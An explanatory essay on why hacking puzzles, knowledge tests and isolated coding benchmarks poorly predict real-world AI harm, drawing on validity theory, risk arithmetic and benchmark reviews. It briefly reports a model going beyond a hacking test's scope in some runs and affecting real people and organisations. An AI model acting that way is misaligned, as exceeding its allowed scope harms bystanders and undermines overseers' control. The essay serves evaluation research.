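# Why hacking puzzles, knowledge tests and isolated coding tasks are poor predictors of real-world AI harm

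## What the tests measure and how they are used to judge danger

Dangerous capability evaluations are tests that AI developers, government institutes and outside laboratories run to find out whether an AI model could contribute to serious harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes their purpose as determining whether a model has abilities that could increase risks to public safety, for instance by helping someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling advanced cyberattacks, or acting autonomously in certain dangerous ways. Much of the evidence comes from capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored automatically or by experts. Three common types are hacking puzzles, tests of scientific knowledge, and self-contained programming tasks.

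The scores matter outside the companies that publish them. Developers' safety frameworks tie levels of ability to precautions, and scores are part of the evidence that a model has or hasn't reached a level. These company policies have served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI.

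A model can contribute to harm in several ways. Someone can misuse it deliberately, such as a criminal who has it write code for a break-in. People can rely on flawed output, as when a patient follows bad medical advice or a company ships code with an unnoticed security hole. An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools over many steps, can also do damage that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Safety frameworks cover these harms unevenly. Anthropic's covers only catastrophic risks, which include the worst misuse and some dangers from autonomous systems, and leaves everyday reliance on flawed output to other policies.

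### Hacking puzzles

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained puzzle, originally from competitions among human hackers, in which the player must find a hidden string called the flag. Cybench, which a Stanford team released in 2024, contains 40 such puzzles from four competitions, in areas such as cryptography, web security and the analysis of compiled programs. The model receives a short description, some starter files and a Linux machine to run commands on. An easy puzzle might supply some scrambled text and the ten-line program that scrambled it. The model reads the program, finds that it moves every letter three places along the alphabet, and shifts the letters back to recover a flag such as "flag{good_morning}".

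Success means submitting exactly the right string, so scoring takes little effort and is hard to dispute. Cybench also has an unusually good measure of difficulty, the time the fastest human team needed to solve each task in competition. These times range from two minutes to almost 25 hours.

A hacking puzzle lacks nearly everything that surrounds a real break-in. Its author planted the flaw and guaranteed that a solution exists. The player doesn't choose a victim, no defender watches the machine, a clumsy attempt has no consequences, and the task ends when a real intruder would start looking for something worth stealing.

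### Knowledge tests

A knowledge test is a set of questions with fixed answers. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), released in 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It is a proxy because its questions border on dangerous knowledge but leave out the most hazardous material, so that the test could be published. LAB-Bench, released the same year by the research organisation FutureHouse, has more than 2,400 questions on biologists' daily work, such as reading figures, searching the literature, spotting errors in protocols and handling DNA sequences. A harmless question of this type gives a DNA sequence and several possible answers for the percentage of its letters that are G or C.

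The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025, is harder and closer to practical laboratory work. Its 322 questions, many with images, are about experiments that have gone wrong. The test-taker must select every correct statement from a list, so guessing rarely works. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own specialities.

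In all these tests the model receives a finished question and succeeds if its answer matches the answer key. The tests leave out the laboratory, the materials, the manual skill and the weeks of failed attempts. They also leave out the person who would have to think of the question. A novice whose cell culture has died may not know which details to mention, whereas a VCT item already includes the relevant ones.

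### Isolated code generation

In isolated coding tasks, a model writes or repairs code outside any running product and is graded only on whether the code passes prepared tests. Later tests followed the pattern of HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python functions that OpenAI released in 2021. The model gets a function's name and a description of what it should do, such as "return true if any two numbers in this list are closer together than a given threshold", and writes the body. OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8 percent on the first attempt. Leading models now score so close to the maximum that HumanEval is mostly of historical interest.

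SWE-bench, which a Princeton-led team introduced in 2023, tests models on real software. It has 2,294 problems that users or developers reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and the text of the report, and must change the code so that the tests that failed because of the bug pass, without breaking any that passed before. This is much closer to a programmer's job than HumanEval was, but the score doesn't measure whether the change opens a security hole, whether the project's maintainers would accept it, or how it behaves once thousands of people depend on it.

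### How scores enter decisions

No framework in force in late 2026 sets a published test score that decides whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, describes its danger thresholds in words and says the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed them. System cards, the long reports that accompany a model's release, show how these judgments are made in practice. The fullest recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model under stricter and looser safeguards. The table compares the card's main thresholds with OpenAI's threshold for the most dangerous hacking ability.

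| Company and threshold | What a model at the threshold could do | Main evidence | Judgement, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and deploy known chemical or biological weapons | VCT, two long virology design tasks, a DNA-screening test, expert red teaming | Treated as reached |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for the few specialists who could develop new weapons | Expert red teaming, a planning exercise, two biological design and prediction tasks | Not reached |
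| Anthropic, cyber Tier 2 | Run complete cyber operations alone, with new offensive techniques | Four tests of finding and exploiting software flaws | Tier 1, moving closer to Tier 2 |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Replace the research staff, or double the pace of AI progress | Staff experience, an internal debugging test, a combined benchmark index, outside testing | Not reached |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | Attack many hardened systems without human guidance | Automated tests and expert assessment | Reached by GPT-6 Astra |

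Knowledge tests matter most for judging whether a model has reached CB-1, the lower biological threshold. Anthropic decided in advance what scores would count as notable: 0.80 on the long virology tasks and the expert average of 0.221 on VCT. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the virology tasks and 0.58 on VCT. From this and the other evidence, Anthropic concluded only that the model "may cross" CB-1, and it applied the corresponding protections, as it had for earlier models. VCT scores no longer help much in judging which model is more worrying. Claude Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version of the test software and lost by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one, and Anthropic regards neither gap as meaningful.

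The CB-2 decision relies more on human judgement. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, notes that Anthropic already treats several models as past CB-1, so the remaining question is whether a model can replace or greatly speed up experts. Anthropic ran automated tests for this, including an RNA design challenge that compared the model's results with those of 57 skilled human participants. But it said it kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because of the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch. A multiple-choice test could hardly have revealed any of these. Anthropic also placed the successor, Mythos 5.2, below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's system card, but asked for "clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the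 threshold".

Cybersecurity tests have moved from the classic puzzles to real software. The four in the Mythos 5.1 card do not include Cybench. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and automatic checkers record how far it gets through 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. This is far more informative than a single flag, but the model is still shown the flaw in advance and faces no defenders.

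OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections. Astra's place at OpenAI's top level and Mythos 5.1's place in the lower of Anthropic's two tiers don't show that Astra was the more dangerous model, because the companies define their top levels differently. Meeting either of OpenAI's conditions is enough, while Anthropic's Tier 2 combines full autonomy, new offensive techniques and the ability to adapt and persist inside a target.

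Google's equivalent is the Critical Capability Level, a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra precautions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, describes two groups of risk. The first is misuse, which includes weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and the second covers machine-learning research and misalignment. Google has tested cyber abilities with its own challenges in reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and operational security, according to a comparison of companies' testing in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

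Coding benchmarks affect these decisions less directly. Anthropic reports results on SWE-bench's successors in its chapter on general capabilities, separately from the threshold evaluations. Benchmark results inform the judgement about automated AI research through a combined index, whose trend Anthropic watches for sudden acceleration, and through outside evaluators. One of these, METR (2026), found Mythos 5.2 substantially better at tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. In METR's earlier tests, Mythos 5.1 likewise did very well at speeding up the training of a small language model, where every attempt returns a clear number, but fell short of experts at open-ended research and conceptual argument. The Anthropic researcher whom METR interviewed had formed the same impression from working with the model, so the tests matched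 experience in this case, though the evidence for that is a single interview.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Developers conclude from a low score on these tests that a model cannot yet cause a given harm (ruling out), and from a high score that it is dangerous (ruling in).

Failing a puzzle can rule out a danger. If a real break-in requires a certain skill, and the puzzle requires an easier form of it, then a model that fails the puzzle will also fail at the break-in. This holds even though the puzzle leaves out defenders and victims, because their absence only makes it easier. But the skill must be indispensable, and the failure must be genuine. Whether the failure is genuine depends on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, computing effort and software that testers use to get the best performance out of a model. In one arm of ExploitBench, for example, the software prompts a model that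 has stopped early to keep trying. Similarly, Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training, since refusals would have lowered the scores.

For several years, test scores worked well for judging danger. When Cybench came out, the best models could complete, without hints, only puzzles that human teams had solved within 11 minutes. The best model in the original SWE-bench study fixed about 2 percent of the problems. When scores were this low, nobody had to settle how closely a puzzle resembles a real attack, and a simple test was enough to justify releasing a model without special protections against catastrophic misuse.

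Scores then rose past the human baselines. In the original VCT study of April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent, about twice the expert average. The next month Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, saying it had not established that the model was over the weapons threshold but could no longer clearly rule it out. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biology with its ChatGPT agent in July. Later, before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability, a level above the High rating of earlier models. By February 2026 Anthropic had rewritten its policy to put less weight on binary thresholds and more on overall risk assessments. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes this change.

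Models now pass these tests, so the results can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. Developers can still rule one out where they can build a hard enough test. In Anthropic's internal debugging test, CoBench, a model is given a past state of the company's systems and has to find the causes of faults that engineers had tracked down. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and it counts Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that the model can't replace them. The score is only a rough measure. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, though Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for the same kind of work.

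Showing that a model is dangerous is much harder than ruling danger out, because success in the real world may depend on things the test leaves out. A VCT score of 0.58 is more than two and a half times the expert average, but those experts can grow a virus, and the score doesn't show that a novice using the model could. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in the range of Anthropic's upper threshold for manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Anthropic also plans to retire the DNA-screening test, whose automatic grader may reject workable designs and pass ones that would never yield a functioning virus.

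Whether a high score leads to harm also depends on uplift, propensity and safeguards. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already have, so a model that knows a great deal may add little for someone with a good search engine and a textbook. Propensity is what a model tends to do when it could do several things. It matters most for damage that an agent does unasked, and counting captured flags doesn't measure it. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that restrict what users can get a model to do.

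Safeguards can make the hacking ability measured in a model very different from what the public can use. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off and obtained the strongest overall hacking results of any model it had released. In Fable 5.1, the public version, a filter passes flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The filter triggered consistently throughout the hacking tests, so Fable 5.1 performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8. That difference between Mythos and Fable would disappear if someone got past the filter, which Anthropic describes as extremely difficult but not impossible.

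## Why a test score may not carry over to the world

Measuring hacking ability alone can't show that a criminal could do much less with Fable 5.1 than with Mythos 5.1. Psychologists and educators face a similar problem when they use a test to predict how someone will manage in a job or at home. They discuss it as a question of validity, and AI researchers have borrowed their concepts.

### Construct, predictive and ecological validity

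A construct is something testers must infer from behaviour because they can't observe it directly, such as intelligence or skill at hacking. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl formalised the idea in 1955, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks. A hacking benchmark lacks construct validity if, for example, models score well on it because they have memorised published solutions.

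Predictive validity is the measured relation between test scores and a later real-world outcome. An entrance exam has it if applicants with higher marks later do better in their courses. For AI, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) takes the outcome to be a system's performance in real use, but the outcome could equally be the amount of harm that follows. Ecological validity is the degree to which a test result holds in real use.

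A test can be valid in one of these ways and not in another. A benchmark could measure hacking skill perfectly and still predict little about theft, if the thieves' main difficulty is laundering the money. Consistent scores don't show that a test is valid. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can produce the same score every time while covering too little of the ability it is meant to measure.

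Validity also depends on what someone concludes from the score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) therefore centers its framework on the claims people make from test results. In a late 2025 talk, *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel illustrates this with GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic presented Claude Opus 4.5's score of 87 percent as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. One user might take the same score to mean that the model can write a research paper, and another that it can help with school homework. The score supports the homework claim far better than the other two, since writing a research paper requires much more than choosing among answers someone else has written.

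Danger tests often start from a concept as broad as "reasoning". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observe that AI researchers tend to go from a vague concept to a test without defining what the concept covers. A definition of "dangerous hacking ability" would state which targets the model can attack, with how much human help, and against what defences. OpenAI's definition of Critical does some of this, but a count of captured flags doesn't correspond to any part of that definition.

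Even when the concept being tested is clear, several inferences separate the score from the harm. If a model solves 40 hacking puzzles, it can probably solve similar ones. Predicting harm also requires inferring that the model could break into a company, that criminals would use it to do so, and that victims would lose money. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) shows that good evidence for each inference isn't enough, because the inferences may not connect. Suppose one study finds that a model solves hacking puzzles and another finds that criminals who use the model earn more. If those criminals used it to translate emails, the two studies don't show that puzzle-solving ability increases criminals' earnings. Reynolds also describes a real case in which companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented content because the tools drew their answers from retrieved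 documents. A later evaluation found invented content in the answers to more than 17 percent of queries.

The most direct check is to compare test scores with actual harm. Researchers can try this for frequent harms, such as fraud or security holes in software, but not for the worst ones. They can't correlate VCT scores with the number of AI-assisted epidemics, for example, because none is known to have happened. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly left out criterion validity, the agreement between a test and an accepted outside standard, because no such standard exists for the abilities and tendencies it reviewed.

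### How ecological validity changed its meaning

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s for the correlation between a cue that someone can perceive and the hidden fact that the cue signals, which is a much narrower idea than realism. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* explains this with the example of guessing a stranger's age. The observer can see only cues such as grey hair or wrinkles, and grey hair has high ecological validity if it correlates strongly with age. Brunswik used a separate term, "cue utilisation", for the correlation between the cue and the observer's guess. The two correlations can differ, because an observer may rely heavily on a poor cue or ignore a good one.

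A benchmark score is also a cue to something that can't yet be observed, the harm a model will do. A company's decision to release the model is its guess about that harm. In Brunswik's sense, the score's ecological validity would be its correlation with harm, which is close to what testers now call predictive validity. Developers' close attention to a score shows that they rely on it, but isn't evidence that it predicts harm.

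Brunswik also wanted psychologists to choose their experimental situations as carefully as their volunteers. According to *Keep it real*, he accused the field of a double standard, since researchers sampled people to generalise to a population but picked the tasks by hand. In his alternative, representative design, the experimenter first specifies the range of situations that the conclusion should cover and then samples from it. By this standard, Cybench's 40 puzzles can represent competition puzzles, but nobody drew them from the networks that criminals attack. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) describes how later psychologists merged ecological validity with representative design, until "ecological validity" meant little more than resemblance to "the real world".

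Neuropsychologists needed to know whether a patient who does well on memory and planning tests in a quiet clinic can also cook a meal or manage money. In the 1990s they divided ecological validity into verisimilitude, the degree to which a test resembles the demands of everyday life, and veridicality, the degree to which its scores correlate with how patients function in everyday life. Testers can judge verisimilitude by examining the test, but they need data on patients' lives to establish veridicality.

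Researchers often treat a test's realistic appearance as proof that it predicts everyday functioning. *Pitfalls in research on ecological validity of novel executive function tests* (2024) reviewed 32 articles that claimed ecological validity for new, lifelike tests of planning and self-control. Only 60 percent based the claim on how well scores predicted everyday functioning. The others relied on evidence such as correlations with other tests or feedback from participants. Most of the studies that examined prediction had small samples and measured everyday functioning with rating scales.

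A realistic test can predict real-world behavior poorly if it copies the visible features of a situation but omits the one that decides the outcome. A simulated bank might have a convincing website, invented employees and years of plausible email, but no security team. Realistic tasks are also long and expensive, so a test usually contains few of them, which makes the score depend more on luck. A model with a 50 percent chance of passing each task has a 19 percent chance of passing at least four out of five.

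A test may also measure a step that never held criminals back. Early research found that language models write convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) looked at phishing in the year after ChatGPT's release. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in 2023, and an industry group saw a sudden drop that it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. They infer that writing emails was probably not what limited scammers. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, a test of fluent writing measures the wrong skill for those scams. But the figures cover only one early year, and scammers may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

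Tests that look nothing like daily life can still predict how well people function in it. *The ecological validity of neuropsychological tests*, a review of research on everyday cognitive skills, found that many standard tests predicted these skills moderately well, and best when the outcome matched the ability being tested. Scores can also overstate or understate everyday ability. According to *Neuropsychological Research in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, patients may do well in a quiet room and struggle at home, or do worse in the clinic because the assessment makes them anxious. Hacking puzzles could likewise be a useful guide to break-ins even though they are artificial, but showing this would require data on break-ins.

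### What the tests leave out

Each missing piece of context can distort an estimate of harm, and most can distort it in either direction.

| Left out of the test | Why the score may overstate harm | Why it may understate harm |
|---|---|---|
| User | A novice may ask the wrong question or miss an error in the answer | An expert may supply the one step that the model can't manage |
| Target | A real system may have no usable flaw, whereas a puzzle always has one | Attackers can look for victims with weaker security than the test |
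| Defenders | They may notice the attack and stop it | No reason: their absence only makes the test easier |
| Safeguards | Refusals, filters and account bans may block the attempt | If testers left the safeguards on, someone who gets past them will do better |
| Time and cost | The work may take more months or money than the attacker has | A determined attacker may spend more than the testers did |
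| Attacker's alternatives | Existing tools may do the job just as well, so the model adds little | A mediocre model may complete a plan when combined with other tools |
| Propensity | A capable model may never do damage unless someone asks | A reckless agent may do damage that takes little skill |

A test contains only the method its designers had in mind, so it is easy to overlook the attacker's alternatives. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite adversarial examples, which are images with small calculated changes that make a computer misclassify them. Researchers had studied these for a decade and demonstrated attacks that could in theory fool self-driving cars. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to a striking lack of documented cases of criminals using them to cause harm. People who wanted to fool a camera usually did something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

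Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that testers can also underestimate an attacker, because criminals may build better software around a model than the testers did.

### A simple model of expected harm

Risk analysts usually identify a hazard, estimate how often it will occur, and estimate the consequences. Lukošiūtė and Swanda apply this scheme to hacking with AI, and a simplified version fits in one line:

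**Expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × average damage per success**

A capability benchmark mostly bears on the middle term. Greater capability may also increase the number of attempts by attracting more users, but that number also depends on the tool's price, the skill it requires and the likelihood of getting caught. Published risk models break all three terms into many more parts.

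The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose criminals use an AI model in 200 break-in attempts a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. Expected harm is then 200 × 0.05 × $100,000, or $1 million a year. Now suppose a new model scores twice as high on a hacking benchmark and the improvement carries over perfectly, so that 10 percent of attempts succeed. If nothing else changes, expected harm doubles to $2 million. If the new model's safeguards block nine in ten attempts before they begin, expected harm is only $200,000. If the model is instead so easy to use that criminals make 2,000 attempts, expected harm is $20 million. Expected harm can therefore differ by a factor of 100 at the same benchmark score.

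Some of this harm would have happened anyway. If the same criminals would have made 150 attempts without any model and succeeded in 4 percent of them, causing $600,000 of damage, the original model is responsible for only $400,000 of the $1 million. Estimating this difference requires knowing what people can do unaided, which a benchmark that tests the model alone doesn't measure.

Multiplying the average chance of success by the average damage can also overstate the expected loss when easy targets are worth less. Suppose attackers target small shops and banks equally often. An attack on a shop has a 20 percent chance of succeeding and would cause a $10,000 loss, while an attack on a bank has a 1 percent chance and would cause a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $2,000 per attempt on a shop and $10,000 per attempt on a bank, so the average is $6,000. Multiplying the average chance of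 success (10.5 percent) by the average damage ($505,000) gives about $53,000, almost nine times the correct figure.

A model's chance of completing a real attack is hard to derive from a benchmark, and can be far lower than its score on single steps, because real attacks have many steps. If an attack takes seven steps and a model manages each one 90 percent of the time, it completes all seven only 48 percent of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). If defenders also have an independent 10 percent chance of detecting the intruder at each step, the model completes each step unnoticed 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) and the whole attack unnoticed only 23 percent of the time (0.81⁷ ≈ 0.23).

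Retries widen this gap. If the model can repeat each failed step once, it passes 99 percent of steps and completes 93 percent of attacks in an undefended test. In a defended network, each extra try gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack. With a 10 percent chance of detection per try, the model completes only 42 percent of attacks.

The same arithmetic means that a modest score can look too reassuring. A model that breaks into one target in five would do poorly on most benchmarks, but an attacker who uses it on ten targets and needs only one victim has an 89 percent chance of success if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). If all ten targets have installed the same security update that defeats the model, ten attempts may be hardly better than one. Small improvements can also have large effects on long attacks. Raising the success rate per step from 90 to 95 percent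 lifts the chance of completing seven steps from 48 to 70 percent.

An average score also doesn't show which steps a model fails. A model that scores 90 percent might fail one time in ten at every skill, or it might be perfect at nine skills and always fail at the tenth. In the second case, it will fail at every attack that requires the tenth skill and succeed at the rest. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete has cleared 85 percent of attempts is little help without the heights of the bars, but knowing that the athlete can clear two metres lets us predict failure at three. The paper proposes rating each test question by the abilities it demands, so that testers can estimate the level at which a model starts to fail. Its subject is office work, but the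 method would suit attacks whose steps experts can list.

### When all models score alike

A benchmark can't predict differences between models that all get the same score. Suppose five models score 98 percent and one of them later proves much more useful to criminals than the rest. A correlation between score and harm can't be calculated, because the scores don't vary. If the scores differ by a point or two, a change in the test software may reorder the models, as happened to Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on VCT.

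Fisher information measures how much a test question helps to separate candidates. *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, introduces it as a tool for choosing benchmark questions. In the Rasch model, a standard and very simple model of test answers, a question yields p(1 − p) units of information about a candidate's ability, where p is the candidate's chance of answering correctly. A question that an AI model has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly yields 0.25 units, while one it has a 98 percent chance of answering correctly yields about 0.02. Testers would need nearly 13 of these easier questions to learn as much as they would from one at 50 percent.

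The formula gives the same low figure when p is 2 percent, so a benchmark that every model fails is equally poor at ranking them. Such a benchmark can still help to rule out a danger.

### The case against general benchmarks, and the reply

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no fixed collection of tasks can measure a general ability. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. Its rooms follow no system, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors. Raji and colleagues think researchers made a similar mistake when they treated scores on ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English language tasks, as measures of vision or language understanding in general.

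Raji and colleagues object partly to how benchmark tasks were chosen. GLUE's creators began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and eliminated many for practical reasons such as licensing or awkward formats. They had no theory of which skills make up language understanding. Benchmark data can also be geographically skewed. In ImageNet, 45 percent of the pictures were from the United States and about 1 percent each from China and India. Whether a score is good enough also depends on its use. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who notes that 80 percent accuracy may be fine for classifying irises, but someone who plans to eat a wild mushroom needs 99 percent or better.

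Raji and colleagues think adding more tasks would not solve the problem. They want benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks, alongside other methods such as audits and error analysis. Their argument applies to danger tests to the extent that these are presented as measures of something general. "Cyber capability" is almost as broad as "language understanding", and Cybench's puzzles came from whichever competitions were suitable. The argument applies less to VCT, which covers one kind of laboratory problem in one field. But Raji and colleagues argue mainly from how the benchmarks were made, and an arbitrary choice of tasks doesn't prove that the scores predict badly. Some of the neuropsychologists' tests also look arbitrary, yet they predict everyday functioning moderately well.

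*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-order effects, such as whether a model's answer is accurate, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using the system, and focuses more on the latter. Benchmarks measure first-order effects but can't show how people interpret an answer, whether they act on it, or how their habits change over months. A model might give correct medical information that patients misunderstand, or make occasional errors that an attentive user always catches.

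Schwartz and colleagues recommend studying these effects through field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over several sessions while researchers record what they do with it. Researchers would randomly assign participants to different versions, as in a drug trial. Schwartz and colleagues pair this with red teaming, where experts or members of the public deliberately try to make the system fail. Field testing suits everyday harms in healthcare, education or employment, but is much less suited to rare and deliberate crimes, because researchers can't ask volunteers to release a virus, and a thousand ordinary users may not include one criminal. Schwartz and colleagues also acknowledge that many people regard such work as slow and expensive, and that even thousands of participants don't automatically reveal effects on a whole society.

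Defenders of benchmarks can reply that every test, including a field test, leaves something out, and that this makes results repeatable. An experimenter who controls the surroundings can tell what caused a change. If two models face the same puzzles on the same machines, the difference in their scores has few possible explanations, whereas two real break-ins differ in target, defenders and luck. Raji and colleagues say they don't deny that benchmarks are useful, and their history of the field supports this. Shared tests in speech recognition and translation let researchers check their progress every hour instead of about twice a year. Before the US government created a common database of faces in the 1990s, nobody could make an informed comparison of face-recognition programs.

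Calling a test unrealistic is also a weak objection on its own. At the end of the nineteenth century, for example, Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pushing a latch, and timed how quickly they learned to escape. His fellow psychologist Wesley Mills protested that cats in small enclosures can't behave naturally. Thorndike answered that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without identifying anything in particular that was wrong with them. Holleman and colleagues side with Thorndike on this point, and ask critics to specify the situation they care about and how the experiment differs from it.

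Applied to AI, Thorndike's answer allows the objection that hacking puzzles have no defenders, because a critic can state how that omission changes the estimate and then test the claim by adding defenders. It rules out the general complaint that the puzzles are artificial. It also leaves the puzzles with a limited use. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that a benchmark unfit as a broad label for an ability may still respond to a meaningful change in a system. A developer could run the same puzzles on every new version of a model and investigate any sudden jump in scores. A field test that takes weeks and hundreds of volunteers would be impractical to repeat that often.

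## Reviews of benchmarks and audits of test runs

Running the same puzzles on every new model is informative only if the puzzles are sound and the models really solve them. Researchers have reviewed hundreds of published benchmarks to learn how people build them, and have read the records of individual test runs to learn how models pass them.

### How researchers build benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the irrelevant ones, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, an expert recorded what the benchmark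 was supposed to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its creators concluded from the results.

Most benchmark creators (78.2 percent) defined the ability they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions covered contested concepts such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About one in eight took all its questions from readily available material, which can skew a test without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam whose questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy because calculators are banned. A good score therefore wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

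Only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so some of the differences they report may be due to chance. About half (53.4 percent) offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 31.2 percent compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, the comparison that matters most for predicting harm.

These percentages are approximate. Two experts separately assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, such as the internal ones in Anthropic's system cards, so it describes the practices of academic researchers better than those of the people who decide whether a model is dangerous.

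*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examines 210 benchmarks that are explicitly about harm. Many of these test whether a model produces toxic, biased or dangerous text, so they measure propensity and safeguards more than ability. The team collected conference papers and preprints and classified them in batches. They found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure. One author classified each benchmark and another checked the result.

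Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81 percent) test only for risks that their creators had specified in advance, often with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new ways to trigger a known type of failure, and just 7 look for risks that safety researchers had overlooked or hadn't foreseen. Tests specified in advance are appropriate for dangers that everyone already recognises, such as help with break-ins, but they give little warning of a harm that nobody thought of.

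Scoring is a bigger problem for estimating harm. Yu and colleagues found that 79 percent of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or only on the share of answers that pass or fail, and that only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. On the rest, a rude joke and usable instructions for a weapon could each count as one failure.

A failure rate also doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1 percent of hateful requests and 80.6 percent of sexual ones. In a large collection of real conversations, about 0.14 percent of requests were hateful and 5.9 percent were sexual. Multiplying each share by the rate at which the model complies gives about 7 hateful answers and 1,150 sexual answers per 100,000 requests. The model fails about four times as often on sexual requests, but users would receive sexual answers about 160 times as often. These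 figures estimate exposure and don't show whether any of the answers hurt someone. Yu and colleagues describe the counts in their review as indicative trends, and the 210 benchmarks aren't a random sample.

A narrower problem in research on AI-driven hacking is that the targets are too simple. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, analysed 16 papers describing 15 attack tools. They found the papers by following references from existing surveys, and included only those that tested a tool on documented targets. Both read the papers and noted recurring themes, then merged their lists and reread the papers.

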